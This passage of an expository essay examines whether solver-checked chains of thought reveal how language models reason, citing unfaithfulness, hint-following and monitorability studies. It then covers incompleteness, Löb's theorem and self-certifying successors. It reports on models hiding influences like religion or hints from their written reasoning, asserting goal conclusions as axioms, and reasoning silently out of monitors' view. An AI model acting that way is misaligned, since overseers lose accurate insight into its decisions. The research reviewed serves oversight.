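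If a trained network used subtraction, a researcher could describe it correctly with either set of rules and prove either set consistent. The rules about remainders would be enough to predict its answers, but predicting what happens when someone switches off the part that subtracts would take the more detailed rules. Seiller remarks that agreeing on axioms even for a simple kind of data is hard and depends on how people expect to use them. Whoever picks a network's axioms has to decide which of its internal quantities stand for something, what they stand for, and how much detail to keep. Those decisions are much of the work of interpreting the network, and a consistency proof can only show that the resulting description doesn't contradict itself.

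## Whether checking a model's written reasoning shows how it reasoned

A chain of thought already contains premises and conclusions, which researchers would otherwise have to construct from the network's parameters. If software can translate its sentences into a formal language, a solver can check whether each conclusion follows from the sentences before it. But the check applies only to the text, and a model can write a valid argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

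### Checking each step with a solver

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a system that makes this check. In a shortened version of their example, the rule is that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. A model writes:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
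3. So Charlie qualifies.

A language model translates each step into logic, so step 2 becomes age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The solver then searches for a case in which the step and everything accepted so far are true. If there is none, the step contradicts what came before. The solver also searches for a case in which everything accepted so far is true but the step is false. If there is none, the step follows from what came before.

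Step 1 comes from the question, so the system accepts it as a premise. Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone, though it looks obvious. The solver treats "age" and "birth year" as unrelated symbols, so it can find a case in which Charlie was born in 2005 and is 40 in 2023. The language model has to supply the unstated premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With this premise, step 2 follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. Step 3 follows from the rule, because anyone at most 18 is under 21.

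Such premises are easy to get slightly wrong. Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had been "Charlie is at most 15", the system would have found a contradiction with the added premise. But that premise sets only an upper limit, which allows Charlie to be 12, so the step would only lack support. A contradiction would also require the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18.

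### How much written reasoning passes

Feng and colleagues tested their system on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Task | Right answers, all chains | Chains that passed | Right answers, chains that passed | Chains that passed with no added premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| Biomedical questions | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 2.9% |
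| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 0.6% |

Almost no chains of reasoning passed unless the system could add premises, so nearly all of them relied on something the model hadn't stated. Listing those premises is useful because people can then dispute them. A second language model judged between 84% and 93% of the added common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the task. Chains that passed were much more likely to have the right answer on the logic puzzles, but passing made little difference on the biomedical questions.

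Models can use the solver's feedback to revise a chain that fails. Revision raised the pass rate on the logic puzzles from 45% to 60%, but the share of passing chains with the right answer fell from 94% to 90%. A revised chain may be a better argument, but it is weaker evidence of how the model first reached its answer.

In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) check each step as the model writes it, and have the model rewrite any step that scores too low. They tried this with seven models on eight sets of questions. With Gemini 2.5 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English, the share of steps that failed a solver's check fell from 76% to 28%, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 79% to 78%. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the share of right answers on a set of logic puzzles rose from 54% to 80%.

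Before any rewriting, Gemini got most of the FOLIO answers right, although three quarters of its steps failed. Some of those steps may have been invalid, but a step also fails if its translation is malformed or if the solver can neither prove nor refute it. A high failure rate therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was bad.

### Errors in translation

A bad translation can also make a step pass when it shouldn't. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. When the models translated and proved together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their output. Most wrong answers came with translations that a judge model rated accurate, and the researchers found no sign that the models systematically distorted translations to get a proof.

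The results were worse when the models had to commit to a translation before writing the proof. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 attempts. In more than half of these, the new axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove. In 12, the additions created a contradiction. A consistency check rules out proofs that work only because the premises conflict, and VeriCoT runs one on every premise it adds.

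Anyone can catch added axioms by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added any, but it sometimes mistranslated the original premises. In one problem, solved in one go, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof, and the judge model missed the error. Kim and colleagues found that such mistakes can leave a translation consistent, so a consistency check can miss them too.

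Developers are now training models to translate better. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes models trained on translations that a solver has run, after the researchers discarded malformed and vacuous ones. It also cites evidence that using a solver can make a model's answers worse when the translation misrepresents the question. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises, not that the premises are true or that the translation matches the English.

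### A valid argument for an answer settled by something else

Suppose the translation is perfect and every step follows. The text may still leave out what settled the answer, as it would in the following case. A bank uses a language model to assess loans. One applicant has a good credit record and spends 45% of their income on debt payments. The model writes:

1. Debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income.
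2. Anyone whose debt payments take up more than 40% of their income is too risky to approve.
3. So this applicant is too risky to approve.

The bank then submits the same application with one more sentence, which mentions the applicant's religion. Now the model writes:

1. The applicant has a good credit record.
2. Anyone with a good credit record is safe to approve.
3. So this applicant is safe to approve.

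Both arguments are valid, and someone who saw only one might well accept its second line as common sense. The sentence about religion determined which argument the model wrote, yet religion appears in neither. A solver given both arguments would detect the conflict between their rules, but a bank normally has only one version of an application. The model could also avoid the conflict by writing, in the first case only, that the debt outweighs the credit record.

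In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, which differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 loan applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

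### Experiments on what determined the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the answer. In an early test of reasoning models, Anthropic slipped hints into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, then checked whether their chains of thought mentioned using them. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, but the test design is still popular. Mirtaheri and Belkin later trained probes on models' internal states from before the models wrote anything (*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, 2026). The probes predicted whether a model would use a hint as accurately as another language model that read the whole chain of thought.

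Another approach is to damage the text and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, had answered correctly. They altered one written step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The continuations ended in a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths and 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

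So on easy problems, someone who used the text to predict the effect of a change would usually be wrong. This doesn't prove that the model ignored its own writing, because it could have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to distinguish these two cases, but the share of each varied greatly with the instructions they gave the model that judged the continuations.

One weakness of the hint experiments is that when a question is easy or the hint gives the answer, the model may not need to write anything, and what it does write may play no part in its answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore studied cases where the model needed to write. They had Qwen3-8B choose among ten thyroid conditions and kept only cases in which its chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought was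 below 1%.

They compared the model's answers over many attempts at each case, with and without one detail, such as the patient's sex. If the model was right in 500 of 1,000 attempts with the detail and 400 of 1,000 without it, then at least 100 of the 500 right answers, or 20%, depended on the detail. In cases where removing the detail made a clear difference, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of right answers, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason.

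The patient's sex affected the diagnosis mostly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, though that reasoning hardly ever gave sex as a reason. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning the model had written without information about the patient's sex and adding that information only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect, so little of the effect came from adjusting the answer at the end. The experiments covered four models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

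Researchers disagree about how to interpret such omissions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that unfaithfulness is systematic and arises partly because a transformer spreads its computation over many parallel paths. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that any short account of such a computation must leave things out, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

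The distinction is fair, but it matters less to someone who wants to understand the network. They need to know whether the omission would lead them to wrong predictions. A doctor who read one of Qwen's diagnoses would expect the same answer for a patient of the other sex with the same test results, and would sometimes be wrong.

### When the model has to write

There is a good argument that the text must contain more of the reasoning when a task is hard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones, and can return to an earlier layer only through the words the model writes. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and the model's layers can carry out at most 100 in a row. The model would have to pass results through its own text at least nine times.

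*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without a readable intermediate step. The paper calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument on models from 2025. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* describes how METR gave the models maths problems they couldn't solve unaided and clues to the answers. Some clues were too complicated to use without writing out the reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

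This is an impressive result, but the standard is lenient. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model meets it by writing that 8 times 2 is 16 and that adding 7 gives 23, even if it gives a false account of where the sum came from. A reader would learn how the model got 23, and could predict that changing the 8 to a 9 would give 25, but would be misled about why the model did that sum. A stricter standard requires the model to admit that it used the clue, and the models did not meet it reliably even with complicated clues. The researchers also had to use what they call a "rather unnatural prompt" to get the models to use the clues consistently.

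Even so, another model that saw only the problem and the solution caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. It caught nearly as many when the clue was so simple that the solver didn't need to write anything. The detection rate was probably high because the models being checked couldn't solve the problems and so had no valid derivation to write down. A formal check might catch such cases too, since the answer would appear without support. It would not help with the loan applications, where the model can write a valid argument for either decision.

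More recent models show a similar pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, questions they could usually answer, along with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint just stated that answer. A complicated one might give it as the letter at (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so this is 26 mod 4, or 2, which stands for C.

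All 11 models silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With complicated hints, it was never more than 5 points, and models that used such a hint worked it out in their written reasoning. In a further test with more kinds of hint, the models often wrote out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. Dhoot suggests that writing it out may be a habit from training, in which case further training could remove it.

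These results are compatible with the thyroid experiment. Decoding a clue takes several steps, which the model has to write down, whereas a patient's sex takes no decoding and can slightly influence many written steps without being the subject of any of them. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become visible once the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. The evidence for the necessity argument is therefore strong for plans and calculations, but much weaker for biases and preferences. Even for calculations, the text helps only while people can read it, and a model might encode necessary steps in a form they can't read.

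Models can also do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

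Added layers don't seem to be the main reason models can do more without writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that depth, as they measure it, has grown slowly in models with public parameters. But depth limits only how many steps a model can take in a row, and a model that has learned better shortcuts can do more with the same number. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do more without writing when initial training has made them better at predicting text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link.

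Some design changes also let a model take more steps before it has to write anything. A looped transformer, for example, passes information through the same layers repeatedly. draganover notes that Astra reportedly has this design.

### When a valid argument is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a model found its argument. If the premises about Charlie are true and the translation is right, he qualifies for the benefit, even if the model guessed the answer and worked backwards. Mathematicians treat machine-checked proofs the same way. A formal check is most useful for questions like these, where agreed premises determine the answer. Errors can then come from the premises or the translation, and people can inspect both. They need to, since 13% of the tax-law chains that passed Feng and colleagues' check led to wrong answers.

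The reply fails when the premises leave room for judgement, as in the loan case. To tell whether it is treating applicants fairly, a bank needs to know what led the model to choose one valid argument over the other. It can find out by changing one detail at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but not by checking either argument more carefully.

Even where a valid argument is enough, it explains the subject rather than the network. Someone who follows the argument about Charlie understands why he qualifies and can work out whether other children do, but still can't predict whether the model will get those children's cases right.

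## What the incompleteness theorems rule out

A solver that checks a model's written argument works within a formal system. Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, proved in 1931, limit what formal systems can prove if they meet certain conditions. A trained network does not meet those conditions just by being a network. The theorems also limit what a system can prove about itself much more than what other people can prove about it. Some researchers nonetheless conclude that nobody could ever prove an advanced AI system consistent or safe, which would leave little point in asking what we would learn from such a proof.

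### The two theorems

The first theorem is about formal systems that meet three conditions:

- An algorithm can list the axioms.
- The system can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic with whole numbers. Seven axioms about counting, adding and multiplying are enough, including x + 0 = x and x × 0 = 0.
- The system is consistent.

Any such system is incomplete, which means its language contains a sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove. All three conditions are necessary. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no algorithm can list it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete. An inconsistent system is also complete, because it proves every sentence.

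According to the second theorem, a system that meets these conditions and has slightly more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic (PA) has enough arithmetic for both theorems. So does ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics.

The proof relies on using numbers as codes for sentences and proofs, so that "T has a proof of this sentence" becomes a statement of arithmetic. For any suitable theory T, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which T proves "G is true if and only if T has no proof of G". The argument then goes as follows:

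1. Suppose T had a proof of G. A computer could check it, and T can reproduce any finite calculation, so T would also prove "T has a proof of G". That implies "not G", so T would be inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if T is consistent, it has no proof of G.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, which T can reproduce. So T proves "if T is consistent, T has no proof of G".
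4. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove "T has no proof of G", and therefore G.
5. By step 1, T would then be inconsistent.

Step 2 is half of the first theorem. The other half, that T cannot prove "not G" either, requires a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser proved the theorem from consistency alone by replacing G with a different sentence.

The second theorem also depends on what the consistency statement means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?* explains. Using Rosser's method, we can list all of PA's proofs and call a sentence "safely provable" if it has a proof that comes before any proof of its negation. If PA is consistent, the safely provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But PA can prove that "0 = 1" is not safely provable. Since PA has a proof of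 "0 is not 1" at some place k in the list, proving this only requires checking that none of the first k proofs is a proof of "0 = 1". The check would succeed even if a contradiction came later in the list. PA can therefore prove a statement that sounds like its own consistency but doesn't exclude contradictions. Similarly, a badly worded specification for a network could be easy to prove without excluding the failures it was meant to exclude.

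### Why a theory's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that even if PA could prove its own consistency, the proof would give us no reason to think PA consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, so anyone who doubted PA before seeing the proof should doubt it just as much afterwards.

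A consistent theory can also wrongly prove that it is inconsistent. If we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, the second theorem implies that the new theory is still consistent. But the new theory proves its own inconsistency, since any proof of a contradiction in PA is also a proof in the new theory.

The second theorem matters mainly for what it implies about other theories. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot prove ZFC consistent either, because ZFC proves everything that PA does. This is why Hilbert could not use elementary methods to justify the rest of mathematics. However, a stronger theory can often prove a weaker one consistent. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and Gentzen proved it with induction up to ε₀.

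The logician Rachael Alvir makes a related point to Wolchover in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* Gödel noted in his 1931 paper that its undecidable sentences are undecidable only relative to one system, and that a larger system can settle them. The theorems do not show that some mathematical questions have no answer.

### When the theorems apply to a network

A pocket calculator does arithmetic with whole numbers, but it has no axioms and proves nothing, so Gödel's theorems don't apply to it. They don't apply to a network that classifies images for the same reason. Verifiers prove theorems about such a network from their own axioms, and the second theorem doesn't prevent this, because the network's behaviour is a separate matter from the verifier's consistency. The proofs do depend on those axioms being consistent, though that is rarely what worries people about a network.

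Incompleteness does not prevent us from proving true specifications about a fixed network on a finite set of inputs. For example, if a chatbot never answers "yes" both to a question on a certain list and to its opposite, we can prove this by running it on every question, because even the seven simple axioms are enough to reproduce a finite calculation. But checking every input can take too much computation, since a model that reads up to 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the inputs can have any length, checking them one by one never ends, and for some idealised transformers no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

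Whether the incompleteness theorems apply to a theory of numbers depends on the kind of number, so a network does not fall under them merely because it computes with numbers. The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has infinitely many solutions in real numbers and none in whole numbers. An algorithm can decide whether any equation built from adding and multiplying has a real-number solution, but no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. In 1948 Alfred Tarski showed that the theory of adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers is complete and that an algorithm can decide every sentence in it. Gödel's proof does not work for this theory because the whole numbers, which he needed as codes, cannot be defined in it.

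Many questions about networks can be stated in the theory of the real numbers that Tarski's algorithm decides. One example is whether a + ReLU(b − a) is at most 1 whenever a and b are real numbers between 0 and 1. Attention layers also use exponentials, which Tarski's result doesn't cover. But a computer rounds every number, so the network it runs has only finitely many possible inputs of any given length.

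*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the theorems only to AI systems whose reasoning amounts to a formal theory with enough arithmetic. This is the right condition, but today's chatbots don't obviously meet it. If we take the statements a chatbot affirms as axioms, they are usually inconsistent, and the theorems don't apply to inconsistent theories. An AI system that outputs a mathematical result only after Lean has checked the proof does meet the condition. However capable it becomes, it will never output a proof that Lean's axioms are consistent, unless they are inconsistent. Its developers could get such a proof by giving it stronger axioms, but they would then have to ask whether those axioms are consistent.

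Buono (2026) argues in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that no finite system of rules, a category meant to include every neural network, can produce the theorem that states its own limits. But PA proves a theorem about its own limits, namely that if PA is consistent, PA has no proof of G. Buono also states that an algorithm can decide which sentences such a system derives, but no algorithm can do this for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

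Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an AI agent cannot always work out how far ahead its predictions are reliable. One step in the argument is that, because a consistent reasoner can't prove its own consistency, it may also be unable to prove that its prediction errors stay small. The claims about consistency and errors both have the form "every case has property P", but so does "x + y = y + x for all whole numbers", which Peano arithmetic proves easily. The shared form therefore doesn't show that the claim about errors is unprovable, and Ganguly would need to connect that claim to consistency in some other way.

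The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the first theorem in 1961 to argue that human minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, people can see that its sentence G is true although the machine can't prove it. The standard reply is that G is true only if the machine is consistent, and people often can't tell whether a system is consistent. For example, the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel in 1932 that the theorems might not apply to a system Church had designed. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

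### Systems that must certify their successors

The theorems create a difficulty for an AI system that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose such a system could replace itself with a faster version that uses the same theory T. Before switching, it would have to prove that the new version's conclusions will be true. For example, T would have to prove "if T proves that this reactor design is safe, then the design is safe".

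Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that T can prove this only if T already proves that the design is safe. It holds for any sentence A and any theory to which the second incompleteness theorem applies. If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A. The second theorem gives a short proof:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Add "not A" to T as an axiom. The larger theory then proves "T does not prove A".
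3. If T does not prove A, then adding "not A" to T cannot cause a contradiction. So the larger theory proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, the larger theory is inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not A" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves A.

The system can therefore certify the new version only for conclusions it has already proved, which defeats the purpose of building a faster reasoner. It could certify a successor that uses a weaker theory, just as ZFC can prove that PA's theorems are true, but repeating this would reduce its reasoning power with every upgrade.

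*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Another option is to let a successor prove theorems but not act on them.

Assuming self-trust without a reason doesn't help. Suppose a system has to press a button once, on any day. Every day it trusts that a later version of itself will press the button, so it never does. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox. Agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but unsound, whereas agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own proofs are inconsistent.

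*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that researchers in game theory and computer science use to model agents. Several of these logics include the principle "if the agent knows A, then A is true". If the language also allows sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's argument applies and every sentence follows. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result.

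In practice, a reasoner can work without full self-trust. ZFC has infinitely many axioms, but any proof uses only finitely many of them, and ZFC can prove that any particular finite group of its axioms is consistent. It can't prove this for all such groups at once. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a self-improving system to have only approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a program that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments, as ARC hopes to do, could trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to estimates. It adds that really investigating this would require a clearer idea of how such a program would work.

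Certifying improvements is difficult even without formal proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a "gate", a program that approves or rejects proposed updates to an AI system. They prove that no gate that always finishes can approve all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose a program counts as good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes an update that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the update itself. The update then outputs 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result still holds if the gate can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

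This result, which Moser and colleagues checked in Lean, still allows gates that never approve a bad update. A gate that rejects everything is one example, but a sound verifier that approves some good updates and misses others would be much more useful. Moser and colleagues also show that a system can reliably find improvements if it judges programs only on what they do within a fixed number of steps and chooses from a finite list. The self-referring construction fails in that setting because the update would have to finish running the gate within the number of steps for which the gate runs the update.

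But a test limited to a fixed number of steps may be a poor one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score on the limited test and lower the true score. A proof that every update passed the test would be correct, but it would give people confidence in the wrong property.

### Coming to trust a theory without proving it

Most mathematicians trust PA although they know it can't prove its own consistency. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can come to trust a theory in a similar way. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises them at each step, while a separate program slowly produces theorems.

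Each sentence's probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means traders can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They prove that an algorithm can meet this requirement, and that many kinds of good reasoning follow from it.

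On each day n, the algorithm can assign a probability to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, these probabilities approach 1 as n increases. With f(n) = 10ⁿ, the claim for day 100 already covers proofs far longer than anyone could write down. The probabilities can approach 1 in the same way for stronger theories, such as ZFC.

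A program could achieve this much by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But if the shortest contradiction were long, it would go on treating an inconsistent theory as consistent for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any series of inconsistent theories that a program can list efficiently, their algorithm learns to give each theory a low probability of being consistent by the day that theory comes up, even if nobody could find the contradiction by then.

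However, even in the limit, the algorithm never becomes certain that PA is consistent for proofs of every length. Gödel showed that PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", so shares in that sentence might always still pay out. If their price approached 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share once the price was below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another once it was below 25, and so on. The trader would never risk more than $1 but could end up with any number of shares, each of which might pay $1. The algorithm must not allow such a strategy, so the price can't approach 0.

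Logical induction is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a reasoner must either prove its own consistency or have no grounds for trusting itself, but it has serious limits. Its guarantees are about the long run and give no useful estimate of how soon the probabilities become reliable. An algorithm that meets the definition of a logical inductor would still meet it if all its beliefs on day 23 were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and a trained network need not reason anything like it.

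The algorithm gives confidence in PA without understanding, because it would learn that bets against PA keep losing but not why. Gentzen's proof explains why by showing that any proof of a contradiction could be rewritten in simpler and simpler forms without end.

### Whether complex cases escape certification

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a different argument for a limit on AI safety. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because a program that prints them usually can't be much shorter than the list of digits itself.

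In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic has a limit L, such that it can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose the theory could prove this for a very large L. We could then write a program that searches the theory's proofs for one showing that a string has complexity greater than L, and prints that string. The program would need to contain only the theory's axioms, the search procedure and the number L. For a large enough L it would be much shorter than L, so the string would have a shorter program than the theory had proved possible. According to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the limit for ZFC is well under 10,000 if we measure complexity by the length of Python programs.

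Hasan applies this to records of what an AI system did. Each record x contains an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should obey. Hasan proves that, once n is large enough, no sound theory can prove any statement of the form

"x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant records above a given level of complexity.

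The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. By Chaitin's theorem, the second half of the statement is unprovable on its own, so the whole statement is unprovable whatever the first half is. It would still be unprovable if we replaced "x complies with the policy" with "x is equal to x", even though we can prove that any string is equal to itself.

Suppose the policy requires a self-driving car to be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. One record gives a speed of 20 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a distance of 60 metres. It also contains a camera image that has very high complexity because of its millions of noisy pixels. The stopping distance is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, which is less than 60, so the record complies. This arithmetic is a proof of compliance, and it doesn't require a proof of how complex the image is.

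The same holds for any policy that a program can check in finite time. If a record complies, running the check shows that it does, and a theory with enough arithmetic can reproduce the run as a proof. One fixed theory can therefore certify every compliant record, however complex. Hasan in effect accepts this by recommending that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output for others to check.

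This reply does not apply to some policies. If the output is a program and the policy is that it must never do harm, however long it runs, there may be no check that always finishes. Some compliant programs may then have no proof of compliance in a given theory. But this happens because the policy covers an unlimited stretch of time, and it can happen with quite short programs.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

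Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that an AI system that reasons consistently and always gives an answer must be wrong infinitely often.

Bastounis and colleagues call a reasoner consistent if it correctly answers every wording of the same problem. For example, they word the question of who is taller, Lisa at 179 cm or John at 178 cm, in two different ways. Gu and Chen's tests also required a model to get every version of a question right. This differs from consistency in logic, where a system that answered "I don't know" to everything would be consistent.

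The paradox involves problems like this one. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which may deliver the drug at different rates, and the total treatment time must be as short as possible. If one treatment is faster, the patient should have only that one. For example, if the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the patient should have the second treatment for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, any split that delivers the full dose is correct.

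The question is not difficult when it gives the rates as ordinary fractions. But Bastounis and colleagues also allow a question to describe a rate by giving a program that computes it to any desired accuracy. Someone who has the AI system's code can use this to write a question that the system gets wrong. The first rate is 1/2. The second comes from a program that produces closer and closer approximations to 1/2 while it runs the AI system on this same question. If the system recommends mostly the first treatment, the program settles on a rate slightly above 1/2. Otherwise it settles on one slightly below. The system's answer is wrong no matter how long it runs before answering. The update that contains a copy of its own gate uses the same trick.

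Bastounis and colleagues stress that this problem differs from others that computers can't solve. If each problem in the collection has only one fixed wording, some AI system answers all of them correctly. Errors become unavoidable only when the system has to accept every wording.

They also describe a way out, which is to let the system say "I don't know". A system can then accept every wording, never give a wrong answer and correctly explain each answer it gives. The user sets a time limit, and the system says "I don't know" if it runs out of time. A long enough limit will produce an answer to every problem in the collection except the one with several correct answers. So the paradox is a good argument against requiring a system to answer every question, but it gives no reason to think that a system must contradict itself or make mistakes.

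One part of the paradox does concern explanation. Bastounis and colleagues prove that an AI system can answer every question in a certain set correctly even though the set includes a question for which no AI system can give a logically correct explanation, meaning a proof. The second incompleteness theorem suggests how this can happen when the proof must be written in a fixed theory, such as ZFC. Let the first rate be 1/2 again, and let the second be 1/2 unless a search through all of ZFC's proofs finds a contradiction, in which case it is slightly higher. An AI system that recommends only the first treatment is right if ZFC is consistent. But a proof in ZFC that this answer is right would also prove that ZFC is consistent, so by the theorem there is no such proof if ZFC is consistent.

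People can still understand the answer. The first treatment is at least as fast as the second unless ZFC contains a contradiction. Anyone who knows this can predict that the right answer would change if someone found a contradiction.

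## How hard it is to decide properties of transformers

Gödel's theorems don't prevent us from proving a great deal about a fixed network, but a proof that exists may still take too long to find. Computer scientists have studied how much computation it takes to decide whether any input makes a transformer output "yes". Many safety questions have this form. For example, to find out whether a network ever contradicts itself, we could build a larger network that outputs "yes" whenever the original affirms both a statement and its negation, then check whether any input makes the larger network output "yes".

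### Degrees of difficulty

Theorists classify questions by how quickly the work of answering them grows with the size of the problem. A question is in the class NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, "Does some setting of these switches turn on the light?" is in NP because anyone who finds such a setting can show that it works. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. Every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case, which roughly means that each extra switch can double the work. A computer that had tried a billion billion settings per second since the Big Bang would have tried every setting of only 118 switches. Most theorists believe that no fast algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

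Verifying a ReLU network is this hard, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has 50 conditions such as "p or q or not r", and each letter can be 1 (true) or 0 (false). If s is the number of true parts in a condition, two units can compute

ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

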